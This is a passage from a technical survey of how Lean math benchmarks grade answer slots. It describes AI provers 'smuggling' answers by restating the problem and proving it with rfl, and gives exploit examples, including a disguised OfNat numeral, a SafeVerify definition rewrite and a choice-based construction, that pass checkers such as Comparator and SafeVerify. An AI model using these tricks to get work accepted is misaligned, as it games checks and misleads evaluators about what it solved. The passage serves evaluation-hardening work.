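The hypotheses may also contradict each other, in which case any statement follows from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this defect in an earlier version of a CombiBench problem. Its condition for a smallest period required certain statements to be false, but Lean's simplifier could easily prove them true. If a comparison includes contradictory hypotheses, any submitted answer might be provably equal to the reference answer. Fine-Eval would still reject a wrong number because the equality it checks has no hypotheses.

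The table shows how rules of increasing generosity treat five submissions. The first and third rows assume real numbers.

| Submitted answer | Reference answer | `rfl` alone | `rfl` and `norm_num` | Five tactics | Any proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/20 | 1/2 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0 | x²/3 + y²/4 = 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| √180/2 | 3√5 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
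| The set of x with x² − 5x + 6 > 0 | The set of x with x < 2 or x > 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The remainder of 16¹⁷ · 17¹⁸ · 18¹⁹ on division by 10 | 8 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Most graders would accept the first two answers and reject the last two, but none of the four rules does that. Rejecting the answer in the last row requires a rule about form. If the slot may contain only digits, the program rejects the unevaluated remainder before comparing anything, and an exact match is then enough for whole numbers.

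## Finding the answer first and proving a fixed statement afterwards

A prover can smuggle an answer only if it gets to choose the answer, so several systems fix the answer before the prover starts. In the permutation problem, a language model would first work out 24024, and the system would write that number into the answer slot. The prover would then receive an ordinary theorem to prove, with 24024 already in the statement. This also suits existing provers, which were trained mostly on theorems with no blank to fill in.

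The shortcut can still appear when the answer is proposed. If the model that proposes the answer only restates the problem, for example as "the number of permutations that move every even number", the prover receives a fixed theorem that `rfl` can prove. A language model that fills in the answer by editing the file may also change the theorem.

### Where a restating answer can still get in

Discover and Prove, the system that Liu and colleagues built, withholds the Lean statement from the language model until the model has an answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, first solves the problem in words. It then checks its solution for mistakes, writes an error report and corrects the solution, for up to 30 rounds. After that, it receives the Lean file, with instructions to copy the final answer into the slot and change nothing else. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then makes 32 attempts to prove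 the completed statement.

The instructions include a worked example, the integral of 1/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1. The solution in words ends with π/4, so the model has to write `Real.pi / 4`. Lean would also accept the integral itself as the answer, but a model with a finished solution has little reason to write that.

Liu and colleagues compared this procedure with two simpler ones. In one, the prover filled the slot itself. In the other, a language model found the answer and filled the slot in a single step before the prover started. The table gives the number of problems solved, including those that require only a proof.

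| Benchmark | Problems | Prover fills the slot | Answer found and filled in at once | Discover and Prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 23 | 19 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| miniF2F (test half) | 244 | 57 | 38 | 201 |
| FIMO | 149 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both simpler procedures often produced smuggled answers, which Liu and colleagues removed by hand before counting. In one FIMO problem from 2009, for example, the answer slot held exactly the set in the theorem, and the proof was `rfl`. The single-step procedure also gave the prover a fixed theorem, so fixing the theorem alone does not prevent smuggling. Smuggling seems to depend on whether the model can see the formal condition while it is still looking for an answer.

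Liu and colleagues argue that their design removes the opportunity to cheat, and for the prover it does. But the model that fills the slot still sees both the blank and the condition, and only its instructions stop it from copying the condition into the blank. The paper mentions no program that compares the edited file with the original, and it reports a manual check only for the two simpler procedures. It would be safer if the model returned only the answer and a program inserted it, because the model could not then change the theorem.

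Enumerate–Conjecture–Prove, the system of Sun and colleagues, finds an answer first and then proves a fixed statement. Its language model, GPT-5.4, is given the Lean statement from the start, so it could easily restate the question as its answer. The system checks each answer against the list of permitted constants before attempting a proof, and sends forbidden answers back to the model for another try. Sun and colleagues also read every solution they counted and found no circular answers. On 75 competition problems from 2026, the same check rejected 19 of the solutions that Lean had accepted from GPT-5.4 working alone, leaving 13. For Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone, it rejected 18 and left 7.

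### Finding the answer is the cheap part

Current language models find most of the answers, and the provers then fail to prove them. Liu and colleagues compared the answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave in words with the reference answers:

| Benchmark | Problems that ask for an answer | Correct answers in words | Solved in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 340 | 293 | 19 |
| CombiBench | 45 | 32 | 1 |
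| miniF2F (test half) | 197 | 197 | 168 |
| FIMO | 70 | 43 | 0 |

(The paper counts 197 such miniF2F problems here and 194 elsewhere.)

With the correct answers supplied, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 problems on the whole of PutnamBench and 215 on miniF2F. Discover and Prove had to find the answers itself and solved 36 and 201, so this requirement lowered the totals fairly little. Discover and Prove's best-known result, 10 problems on CombiBench, is weaker evidence because it comes from a run without the self-checking rounds and only 2 of the 10 problems ask for an answer.

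The self-checking rounds raised the number of correct Putnam answers from 265 to 293, and the count had reached 292 after ten rounds. On FIMO, they reduced failures caused by arithmetic slips from nine to four. They didn't help when the model had misread the question. In a CombiBench problem from IMO 2010, the model added an operation that the problem does not contain.

Sun and colleagues improve the answers by letting the model experiment. GPT-5.4 can write and run Python programs for up to ten rounds, then has up to five tries at stating the answer in Lean. For the 1990 Putnam problem about the sequence Tₙ, a program printed 2, 3, 6, 14, 40, 152, 784 and so on, and the model recognized n! + 2ⁿ. For the AIME triangle problem, a search over small cases printed 245. With these experiments, the model found 303 of 346 Putnam answers and 68 of the 75 answers from 2026, compared with 290 and 58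 without them.

The system then tries a few standard tactics. If these fail, it runs Goedel-Prover-V2-32B up to 32 times in parallel, with up to three rounds of correction in each run. The system solved 17 of the Putnam problems and 18 of the 75 newer ones. The Putnam result is close to that of Discover and Prove, which solved 19 of 340 with the same prover and number of attempts. The two systems find answers in quite different ways, but both find more than 85% of the answers, so the prover is probably what limits how many problems they solve.

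The division of labor also saves money. The Putnam run cost about $475, including $24.50 for finding the answers. Sun and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 alone would have cost about $1,430 for the same number of attempts. On the 75 newer problems, the system cost $111 and solved 18, while GPT-5.4 alone cost $341 and solved 13.

### Refuting wrong candidates

If a candidate answer is wrong and the statement is faithful, the negation of the theorem is true, and a prover can try to prove that instead. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof used this at the 2024 IMO. Four of the five non-geometry problems asked for an answer. Experts wrote the problems in Lean with `sorry` in place of the answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model with access to Python, proposed 500 candidates. The team tuned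 this step to include the right answer, even if that meant including many wrong ones, and the right answer was among the candidates for all four problems.

AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

The rates may differ so much because of the problems themselves. Problem 1 asks for all real α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. One counterexample refutes the candidate answer "all integers". When α = 1 and n = 2, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

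In Problem 6, the task is to find the smallest c such that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values for every function f in a certain class of functions on the rational numbers. The answer is 2. To rule out 3, a prover has to show that no function in the class gives more than two values, and to rule out 1, it has to construct a function that gives two. Together these steps make up the full solution, so no wrong candidate is easy to eliminate.

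After this filtering, AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved, training on variants of the problem during that time. It never solved Problem 5, although the right answer was on the list.

Refutation doesn't catch smuggling, because an answer that only restates the problem is true. It survives every attempt to disprove it and ends up among the most promising candidates. Hubert and colleagues describe no automatic check on the form of an answer. They didn't need one at this competition, because the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the finished solutions by the official rules. A system that works through thousands of problems without human judges would need such a check.

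Google DeepMind's public account of the result, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), is less precise about which system found the answers. It credits AlphaProof with "determining the answer and proving it was correct". Its acknowledgements mention separate informal systems for determining final answers, but only the later paper explains Gemini's part.

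Sun and colleagues also send the negation of each theorem to the prover. If the prover proves the negation, the system records the answer as a failure and asks GPT-5.4 for another, up to a total of two answers. This recovered one correct answer among the 75 newer problems and none on PutnamBench, where 43 answers remained wrong. Disproving a wrong answer to a hard problem can be as difficult as proving a correct one.

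### One proof for several candidates

A system that tests candidates separately pays for a new proof search each time. Lin and colleagues trained a prover that considers all of them in one call. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A small language model answers the question eight times, and its distinct answers become the candidates.
2. Another model writes a Lean statement with one of the candidates in it. A program then cuts the candidate out, which leaves a reusable template.
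3. The prover receives the template and the candidates. It returns one proof and a short list of the values for which it expects that proof to work.
4. A program inserts each listed value into the template, attaches the proof and runs Lean.

The same proof text can work for several values because many tactics work by computation. For example, `by decide` proves both that 3 divides 12 and that 6 divides 12.

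The prover may also propose its own value, but only if every candidate is an integer or a finite decimal, and the new value must be one too. This rule excludes restated answers without needing a reference answer, since a number written in digits cannot repeat the problem's condition. The rule doesn't apply to the candidates, so the procedure would not reject "the set of x with x² = 4" if the first model offered it. However, the first model answers in words, so no proof checker would reward it for such an answer.

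Lin and colleagues trained two provers, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They started from existing provers, taught them the format on about 5,000 examples, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and learns from a score for each. The score is:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format, altered statement or forbidden command such as `sorry` | 0 |
| Valid format, but Lean accepts none of the listed values | 0.1 |
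| Lean accepts one value | 1 |
| Lean accepts two or more different values with the same proof | 2 |

A program checks that the values differ, so the prover cannot get the top reward by listing 2 and 2.00. The top reward is an unusual choice because a language model had filtered the training problems to keep only those with a single answer. On such a problem, two different values can pass only if the Lean statement is faulty, so the prover gets the most reward when it finds a fault. This is useful for cleaning a dataset but could be harmful if the aim is to pick the right answer. The harm was small in the answer-selection tests, where between 0.7% and 1.2% of the values that Lean accepted were wrong, depending on the prover.

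Those tests used 630 problems from MATH-500 and from the AMC and AIME competitions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Lean statements, and each method had eight prover calls per problem. When the weakest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, proposed candidates, the smaller prover proved the correct answer for 40.5% of the problems. The prover it started from, which tested candidates one by one, did so for 34.6%. With the strongest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 43.7% and 42.9%.

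The saving in compute is larger. Across both pairs of provers, the joint method needed 16,400 prover tokens per problem to match the accuracy that separate proofs reached with 104,700. It also needed only 45% as much Lean checking time.

A majority vote among the eight answers is a strong baseline. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the vote alone was right on 52.9% of the problems, and using the proved answer where there was one and the vote otherwise raised this to 59.8%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the vote alone was right on 94.1%, and adding proofs raised this only to 94.6% or 94.7%, because most of the problems with a proved answer were ones the model already answered consistently.

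### Two proved answers to a question that has one

Proving a fixed theorem with the answer written in digits establishes nothing about the original problem if the translation is wrong. Lin and colleagues use their method to test for this. If a question has exactly one answer and Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the formal statement must be faulty.

The word problem about 12 candies shows how the test works. Its formal version requires only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepts 6 as well as the correct 3:

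```lean
-- two values, each with its own proof
example : (3 : ℕ) ∣ 12 := ⟨4, rfl⟩
example : (6 : ℕ) ∣ 12 := ⟨2, rfl⟩

-- two values, one proof text
example : (3 : ℕ) ∣ 12 := by decide
example : (6 : ℕ) ∣ 12 := by decide
```

Either pair exposes the fault, but training rewards only the second kind, where one proof covers both values.

Many of the faults in the paper's examples are contradictory assumptions, which make every value provable. One problem defines a function f on the positive integers by the rule that the sum of d · f(n/d), over all divisors d of n, is always 1, and the goal is to find f(2023). In the formal version, f takes natural numbers as values. But n = 1 gives f(1) = 1, and n = 2 gives f(2) + 2f(1) = 1, so f(2) = −1. No function into the natural numbers satisfies the rule, and Lean accepted both 0 and 1 as the answer.

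In another example, the prover must supply the quotient when x⁶ − 3 is divided by x + 1, but the statement does not require the remainder to be a constant. Any polynomial then works as the quotient, because the remainder can be chosen to make the equation hold.

Lin and colleagues ran the test on statements from three openly available translation models, with eight candidates for each statement and ten attempts by each prover. Lean accepted at least one value for 46% of the statements, and the test flagged 5.4%. The flagged share was 4.5% for the strongest translator and 6.5% for the weakest. Results were worse on harder problems such as AIME 2024, where Lean accepted a value for 23.9% of the statements and the test flagged 11.7%, about half of the accepted ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote much better statements, and the test flagged faults for 11 of 626 problems (1.8%).

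Including further runs, the test flagged 225 statements, or 6.1% of those by the three open translators. Two language models that were not told why the statements had been flagged both judged 187 faulty and 17 faithful. Both reversed their verdicts on all 17 when they were told that two values had passed. The reversal is weak evidence that the 17 are faulty, because the follow-up question pushed the models towards it. The logic of the test is better evidence, provided that the question has only one answer.

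The two-answers test misses many faults. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues gave the smaller prover only wrong candidates and did not let it propose other values. Lean still accepted a value for 6.6% of the statements. These statements must all have been faulty, because every candidate was wrong, yet the test flagged only 2.5%. The test can miss a faulty statement because the only provable value is a wrong one, or because the prover does not find a second provable value.

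### When the right answer is not among the candidates

A weak model often fails to propose the right answer. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B gave eight responses to each problem, and for a third of the problems none was correct. A method that only chooses among candidates cannot solve them.

Letting the prover propose its own numbers helps most when the list of candidates contains only wrong answers. In that case, the share of statements for which Lean accepted a value rose from 6.6% to 22.3%. When the list always included the right answer, the share rose only from 33.9% to 35.7%. These figures include some wrong answers that Lean accepted because the statements were faulty, but most of the larger increase presumably comes from correct answers. With no candidates, the share was 26.1%, which suggests that a list of wrong answers is worse than no list. Lin and colleagues looked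 through the answers from the run without candidates and found none that copied the condition in the question.

The systems differ in how they deal with a missing answer, and their costs are hard to compare because each paper measures something else.

| System | Answers tried | What stops a restating answer | If no proposed answer is right | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover and Prove | 1 | The model finds the answer in words first | The proof attempts fail | 32 proof attempts per problem |
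| Enumerate–Conjecture–Prove | Up to 2 | A list of permitted constants | The model tries again if the prover refutes the first answer | About $475 for 346 problems |
| AlphaProof at IMO 2024 | 500 | Human judges | Did not happen | Up to 10 minutes per candidate, then 2 to 3 days per solved problem |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to 8, plus new numbers | New answers must be integers or finite decimals | The prover may propose a number | 16,400 prover tokens per problem |

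The choice of method depends partly on the type of question. The method of Lin and colleagues suits questions with a single numerical answer. For a set, a function or an expression with roots, the prover can only choose from the list, and the template works only if a program can swap one answer for another without changing the rest of the statement. Discover and Prove and Enumerate–Conjecture–Prove accept answers of any type, but the list of permitted constants in Enumerate–Conjecture–Prove offers little protection for infinite families. Yes-or-no questions don't need a model to propose answers, because the prover can attempt both the claim and its negation, and whichever proof succeeds settles the answer.

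## Judging answers when no correct answer is on file

Open research questions have no reference answer yet. Tasks that ask for a construction, such as an algorithm, may have so many correct answers that no single one can serve as a reference. In both cases Lean can still check the proof, but a person or another program has to decide whether the answer does more than restate the question.

### Open questions in Formal Conjectures

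In May 2026 *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of research problems in Lean, held 2,615 statements, of which 1,029 were open. Some of them ask for a value. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, asks how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. By 2018 mathematicians had narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7. The README file of *Formal Conjectures* states the problem like this:

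```lean
theorem HadwigerNelsonProblem :
    UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber = answer(sorry) := by
  sorry
```

The project defines its own marker, `answer(...)`, as a slot for the answer inside the theorem, so the author can state the problem without committing to a number. A solver could copy `UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber` into the slot and finish the proof with `rfl`.

The README warns about such answers and adds that the repository does not try to decide whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. Google DeepMind's *FormalConjectures.Util.Answer*, the documentation page for the marker, says that any replacement for the proof's `sorry` will do if Lean accepts it, but that evaluating an answer is "a job for human mathematicians, not Lean alone".

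Under the README, a research problem counts as solved when experts in the field widely accept a solution, with or without a Lean proof. The paper on the collection adds that any result on an open conjecture triggers a manual inspection. But its formal criterion for a correct submission is that the kernel accepts it with no more than the three standard axioms, which it presents as a way to avoid the ambiguity of human grading. The criterion is reasonable for a theorem without an answer slot. For the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, though, the copied expression meets the criterion, and only the manual inspection would stop it from counting as a solution.

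Inspecting answers by hand is practical here because solutions are rare. The maintainers have reclassified only 17 problems as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof, out of a fixed set of 100 open problems from the first release.

Yes-or-no questions need less judgment. In *Discussion*, the thread Firsching (2025) opened for the project, Eric Wieser explained that a statement should use the marker if its English version is an instruction or ends with a question mark. By default, Lean then treats an unfilled yes-or-no slot as `True`, so the theorem becomes the claim itself. A prover can settle the claim by proving or disproving it, and has no slot in which to restate the question. Later releases replace the marker with a companion definition for the answer, which a solver can still fill with any term of the right type.

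### Answers that the solver can edit

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) examined in *h1* how such slots affect a test on open problems. Their system, h1, gives a language model access to Lean and keeps it working on a proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the system settled eight of 236 problems that the team had selected as open from *Formal Conjectures*. All eight results are definite claims, such as the existence of a certain quantum state. An appendix lists defects in other statements, including "editable answers", where the submission can change a definition that the theorem refers to.

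If the prover can edit the answer, it can turn an equality into a comparison of an expression with itself, as in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. It can also make a claim about growth trivial. Suppose a problem asks how fast a quantity a(N) grows with N. If the theorem requires only that the submitted function grow no faster than a(N), the zero function passes. If it requires only an upper bound on a(N), a function that grows extremely fast passes.

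The checker that Moalla and colleagues use accepts a disproof of a statement as well as a proof, which is useful if the problem's author has chosen the claim. But a solver that chooses its own answer can choose a wrong one and refute it. For example, it could propose that the plane needs 0 colors and prove that this is false, without showing how many colors the plane does need.

When a formal problem's answer slot is faulty, solvers can be left able only to refute answers. Problem 16 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems is an example. It asks for the size of the largest subset of {1, ..., N} with no solution to x + 3y = 2z + 2w in distinct integers. The formal version required the same natural number as the answer for every N. But for N = 1, 2 and 3 there are fewer than four integers to choose from, so the whole set qualifies and the sizes are 1, 2 and 3. No single number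 is right for all N. A solver could refute whatever number it had picked by checking these small cases, and learn nothing about large N. Moalla and colleagues replaced the number with a function of N and stated a bound on its growth.

In Open Quantum Problem 13, the missing answer is the maximum number of mutually unbiased bases. Each basis corresponds to a measurement with d possible outcomes on a d-dimensional quantum system. Two bases are mutually unbiased if a system prepared in any state from one basis gives all d outcomes of the other with equal probability. In dimension 6, the conjectured maximum is 3. If the answer were editable, a solver could submit "the maximum number" without proving what that number is. The repaired statement, `IsMaxMUBCount 6 3`, includes the conjectured value, so a prover has to prove or disprove that the maximum is 3.

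Specifying the answer in this way prevents smuggling, but it requires a conjecture about the answer and tests only that conjecture. Disproving the repaired statement would show that the maximum in dimension 6 is not 3, but someone would still have to find the right number.

The second repair is to remove the editable definition and have the theorem claim that an object meeting every intended condition exists. One of the eight solved problems already has this form. The problem is to determine whether nine quantum systems with ten levels each can share a state in which any four of them, viewed on their own, look completely random. The theorem is that such a state exists. Even a proof that uses the axiom of choice settles the problem, because the problem doesn't require an explicit description of the state.

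The same repair would make the Hadwiger–Nelson problem trivial, because "There is a number equal to the number of colors needed" is true whether that number is 5, 6 or 7. Moalla and colleagues exclude problems that ask for an exact answer if rewriting them would discard the mathematical question.

### A benchmark that asks for constructions

In applied mathematics, the goal is often to find the object itself. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBER, a benchmark of 200 problems from optimization, convex analysis, numerical algebra and probability. Of these, 118 require only a proof. The other 82 require a construction first: 42 require a value or formula, 21 an algorithm, and 19 a reformulation of a problem into a standard type.

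One example is the problem of minimizing ½xᵀAx − bᵀx over all vectors x, where A is a symmetric positive definite matrix and b is a fixed vector. The expected answer is x = A⁻¹b. If the theorem claims only that a minimum exists, a prover can prove it without finding the formula. Yang and colleagues show this with an easier task, finding the point of the unit ball closest to its center. The answer is the center, but the sample proof shows only that a closest point exists, because the ball is compact and the distance is continuous.

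AMBER therefore puts the construction into a definition of its own, followed by a theorem about it. The definition takes A and b as inputs, but not the property that the answer should have or a proof that an answer exists. Yang and colleagues call this a strict syntactic barrier against shortcuts. It is much weaker than that, because a solver can write the property out inside the definition. For a function of one real variable, the shortcut looks like this:

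```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def answer (f : ℝ → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  if h : ∃ x, ∀ y, f x ≤ f y then h.choose else 0

theorem verification (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : ∃ x, ∀ y, f x ≤ f y) :
    ∀ y, f (answer f) ≤ f y := by
  intro y
  unfold answer
  rw [dif_pos h]
  exact h.choose_spec y
```

The definition takes only f as input. It returns a point where f is smallest if there is one, and 0 otherwise. In the problem with A and b, the solver could write the quadratic expression into the definition without giving the formula A⁻¹b. The solver could then prove that the expression has a minimum with a general theorem about continuous functions that grow without bound in every direction.

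The prompt asks for a complete solution and includes an instruction against restating the problem as the answer, "Do NOT use the problem itself to answer it." The scoring rule does not enforce this instruction. A problem counts as solved if Lean compiles both the definition and the proof in at least one of 16 attempts. A language model and at least two Lean experts reviewed each problem, but they compared the formal statement with the original text before any model had submitted an answer.

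The best models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Gemini-3.0 Pro, solved 12 problems (6% of the benchmark), none of them from the harder half. Some of the 12 may ask only for a proof, with no answer to smuggle, and a person could read the solutions to the rest in an afternoon.

Yang and colleagues also compared prompts on the problems from optimization and convex analysis. A prompt that asked explicitly for a construction and then a proof led to 8 solutions out of 100. A plain request to complete the file led to 6, and a request for a proof alone led to 5. They report that models given the last prompt often used the axiom of choice to avoid computing anything. This suggests that instructions influence how models answer, but a difference of three problems is small, and the scores don't show how many of the 8 accepted answers were real constructions. (The appendix also describes this experiment as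 using 20 problems, not 100.)

### Rules about the form of the answer

If the answer to an open question is a whole number, requiring it to be written in digits makes a reference answer unnecessary. For example, if the answer slot in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem accepted only digits, a submission of 6 with a valid proof would settle the problem, provided the formal statement is correct. The rule doesn't work for answers that are formulas or rates of growth. It also gives no credit for partial results, so a proof that the plane needs at least 6 colors, which would be a major advance, would have to be stated as a separate theorem.

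Requiring an algorithm covers more questions, but a correct program can take too long to run, like the primality test for 2¹²⁷ − 1. For example, the van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every coloring of 1, ..., N with two colors contains k equally spaced numbers of the same color. A solver asked for W(k) can submit a program that tests every coloring for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To confirm that W(6) is 1132, the program would have to check 2¹¹³² colorings. A time limit would reject this program, but it could also reject a slow algorithm that is a real discovery.

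Whether a ban on `noncomputable` can enforce a request for an algorithm may depend on the number type. One AMBER task asks for an algorithm that solves LX = B, where L is a lower triangular matrix. The expected method, forward substitution, solves for one row of X at a time and divides by the diagonal entries of L. With real entries, Lean cannot compile that division, so the ban would reject the expected method. Without the ban, a solver could skip the algorithm and return L⁻¹B using Mathlib's matrix inverse. With rational entries, forward substitution compiles and Mathlib's inverse does not, so the ban would accept the first and reject the second.

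Another rule forbids the answer from using words that appear in the question. This catches direct copies, such as `chromaticNumber` in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, but a solver can write out the word's definition instead. The rule also rejects good answers. Suppose a problem asks which primes are sums of two squares. The expected answer is 2 and the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. A formal version of that answer would naturally use the word `Prime`, so the rule would reject it. If the rule banned only the sum of squares, a solver could answer "the primes that are norms of Gaussian integers". That repeats the question in other words, because a Gaussian integer is a number a + bi, where a and b are integers, and its norm is a² + b².

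A list of permitted functions, like the one Sun and colleagues use, is harder to evade than a list of forbidden ones. They could correct their lists against known answers, but for an open question nobody knows which functions the answer will need. The list may therefore be so strict that it rules out the solution, or so generous that it accepts a restatement of the question as an answer.

### Model judges and human readers

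A language model can recognize a paraphrase that a list of words misses, such as the one with Gaussian integers. *Formal Conjectures* and AMBER use models to compare formal statements with their sources, but they pass suspected errors to people. Judging an answer is a different task, and a model's verdict can depend on what else it is told, as the reversed verdicts in the study by Lin and colleagues showed. A model judging answers might be too lenient if it is told that the proof is valid. It is safer to show the model only the question and the answer, not the proof or the solver's comments.

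Other signals that need no reference answer are even less direct. Mismatched answers were rare under D-FPS, which derives answers forwards, but that result describes one model's behavior and cannot establish that an individual submission is sound. The test that looks for two proved values detects faulty statements, but an answer that restates the problem can pass even when the statement is correct.

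People can judge whether an answer adds anything, even in cases that no rule anticipated, but they make mistakes with formal text. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, yet the project has fixed 291 incorrect statements. A later audit of 100 statements on mostly solved or elementary problems found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

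An answer is usually much shorter than a statement, and a reader who sees the whole answer can easily spot a copied condition. But a solver can hide the condition behind a chain of new definitions with harmless names, so the reader needs to see those definitions as well as the last line. Answers that simplify the question only partly are harder to judge. If someone expressed W(k) as a sum with 2ᵏ terms, specialists would have to decide whether that was progress, and they might reasonably disagree.

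## Checking submissions and reporting scores

A file that compiles may still contain `sorry`, an added axiom or a reworded theorem, so evaluators compare it with the original problem file. Two free tools do most of this checking. PutnamBench's maintainers have used *SafeVerify*, a script by a developer who goes by GasStationManager, to check some submissions to their leaderboard. The organization that develops Lean built *Comparator* for the AI Mathematical Olympiad competitions. Both tools let a solver put any value of the right type into a blank definition, and neither is documented as showing that value to anyone.

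### What the two checkers compare

SafeVerify takes two compiled files, the submission and the target with its `sorry`s. It runs both through the kernel again, in case a declaration in the submission bypassed the kernel during compilation. Then, for every definition and theorem in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms. It also compares the bodies of definitions, except where the target's definition depends on `sorry`.

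When everything passes, SafeVerify prints "Finished". An optional report lists the kind and axioms of each declaration, and the verbose mode adds details only about failures. An evaluator can't tell from any of this output what the answer was.

The exception for `sorry` also covers complete definitions that merely refer to a blank. Suppose an author writes:

```lean
def answer : ℕ := sorry
def Correct : Prop := 6 * 7 = answer
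theorem result : Correct := sorry
```

`Correct` depends on `sorry` through `answer`, so by SafeVerify's documented rule a solver may rewrite it:

```lean
def answer : ℕ := 0
def Correct : Prop := True
theorem result : Correct := trivial
```

An author can prevent this by writing the equation directly in the theorem.

Comparator doesn't have this weakness, because the evaluator lists the blanks by name and everything else the theorem refers to has to match. For a listed blank, Comparator compares the name, the type and two technical properties, and checks the axioms. A solver can still fill a blank by restating the problem. In the documentation's example, the blank calls for a yes-or-no answer to the Riemann hypothesis, and the solver can fill it with the hypothesis itself. Lean's developers conclude that someone or something else must always check the solution to a problem with a blank definition.

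The gap follows from how such tools were designed. Rute (2025) listed what a trustworthy checker should do, including finding the same theorem in both files and confirming that its type had not changed. In the permutation problem, the theorem ends with the name `brualdi_ch6_11_solution` in both files, so its type is the same expression before and after, although what it claims depends on the value assigned to that name. In the thread where Böving (2025) mentioned the verifier under development at Lean, one suggestion is to run SafeVerify and then read only the short file of statements. If the problem has a blank, the reader also needs to see the submitted answer.

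Both tools also reject some honest work. In *Track checking function in Pantograph* (Aniva, 2025), Eric Wieser gives a theorem about a set of pairs, `{(x, y) | x * y < 0}`. Lean creates a helper definition to take the pair apart and names it after the first declaration that needs it. If a submission defines a similar set earlier in the file, the theorem uses a helper with a different name, and Böving confirmed that both tools reject the submission. An answer slot comes before its theorem, so a solver who correctly answers with a set of pairs could be rejected for the same reason. Böving's workaround is to keep the statement in a separate file that the solver doesn't touch.

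SafeVerify rejects `native_decide`, and so does comparator when only the usual three axioms are allowed. On the permutation problem, both therefore reject Kimina-Prover's proof, which has the computer count the permutations, but accept the unevaluated count with `rfl` as its proof. SafeVerify's documentation points to a separate tool that replaces `native_decide` with explicit proofs. According to the same documentation, SafeVerify does not check for the keyword `noncomputable`, so an evaluator who bans it has to search the source text.

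### The lean-eval leaderboard

Lean-eval is a public benchmark of hard formalization problems, which may contain blank definitions as well as theorems. Solvers write their own files, and a fixed file connects their work to the trusted statement. Under the rules Lean publishes with the benchmark, a problem counts as solved if and only if comparator accepts the submission. According to the Lean leaderboard page, there is no other requirement.

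The benchmark's security notes from Lean describe the risk under the heading "`definition_names` author trap". If the theorem does not determine the definition's value, a solver can pass by supplying a trivial one. There is no automated protection against this, and the notes describe the review of each new problem as "the real guard".

A review of the problem can catch a loose statement, but not an answer that only restates the question. Comparator's developers ask for a check on each solution, but lean-eval's rules provide only for a check on each problem. The risk is probably small for now, because the usual lean-eval problem is a single theorem, and where a problem asks for a construction, anything that meets a good specification may be a fair answer. The risk would be greater with a question such as "how many permutations?", where a solver could get onto the leaderboard by restating the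 question as the answer and proving it with `rfl`.

### An audit in five steps

Suppose someone hands over a solution to `brualdi_ch6_11` that is said to compile. The first step is to confirm that only the blanks changed. Comparator should be the first program to compile the file. Lean can run code from a file while compiling it, and comparator's guarantees assume that nobody has compiled the submission earlier, which an editor may do as soon as it opens the file. The configuration names the theorem and the blank:

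```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["brualdi_ch6_11"],
  "definition_names": ["brualdi_ch6_11_solution"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": false
}
```

The last line turns off an optional check with a second, independently written kernel.

Next, print the answer, and then every definition it refers to that does not come from Lean or Mathlib. The source text is not enough, because even a numeral can be a disguise:

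```lean
noncomputable instance fake : OfNat ℕ 24024 :=
  ⟨Set.ncard {σ : Equiv.Perm (Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8) |
    ∀ i : Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8, Even i.val → σ i ≠ i}⟩

noncomputable abbrev brualdi_ch6_11_solution : ℕ := 24024
```

Lean looks up the meaning of a numeral through a class called `OfNat`, and `fake` tells it to read 24024 as the unevaluated count. The theorem then follows by `rfl`. A solver who has worked out 24024 informally can use this to skip the proof. That is a tempting trade for current models, which find answers far more often than they prove them. Neither checker forbids extra definitions, and a script that compares the text of the answer with the reference would see a perfect match. (Fine-Eval would reject the file, because it allows no changes outside the blanks.) This command reveals the disguise:

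```lean
set_option pp.all true in
#print brualdi_ch6_11_solution
```

It displays the answer without abbreviations, so an ordinary numeral appears with Lean's standard instance, `instOfNatNat`, while this one appears with `fake`. A program that enforces a digits-only rule should likewise inspect the definition Lean has stored rather than the characters in the file.

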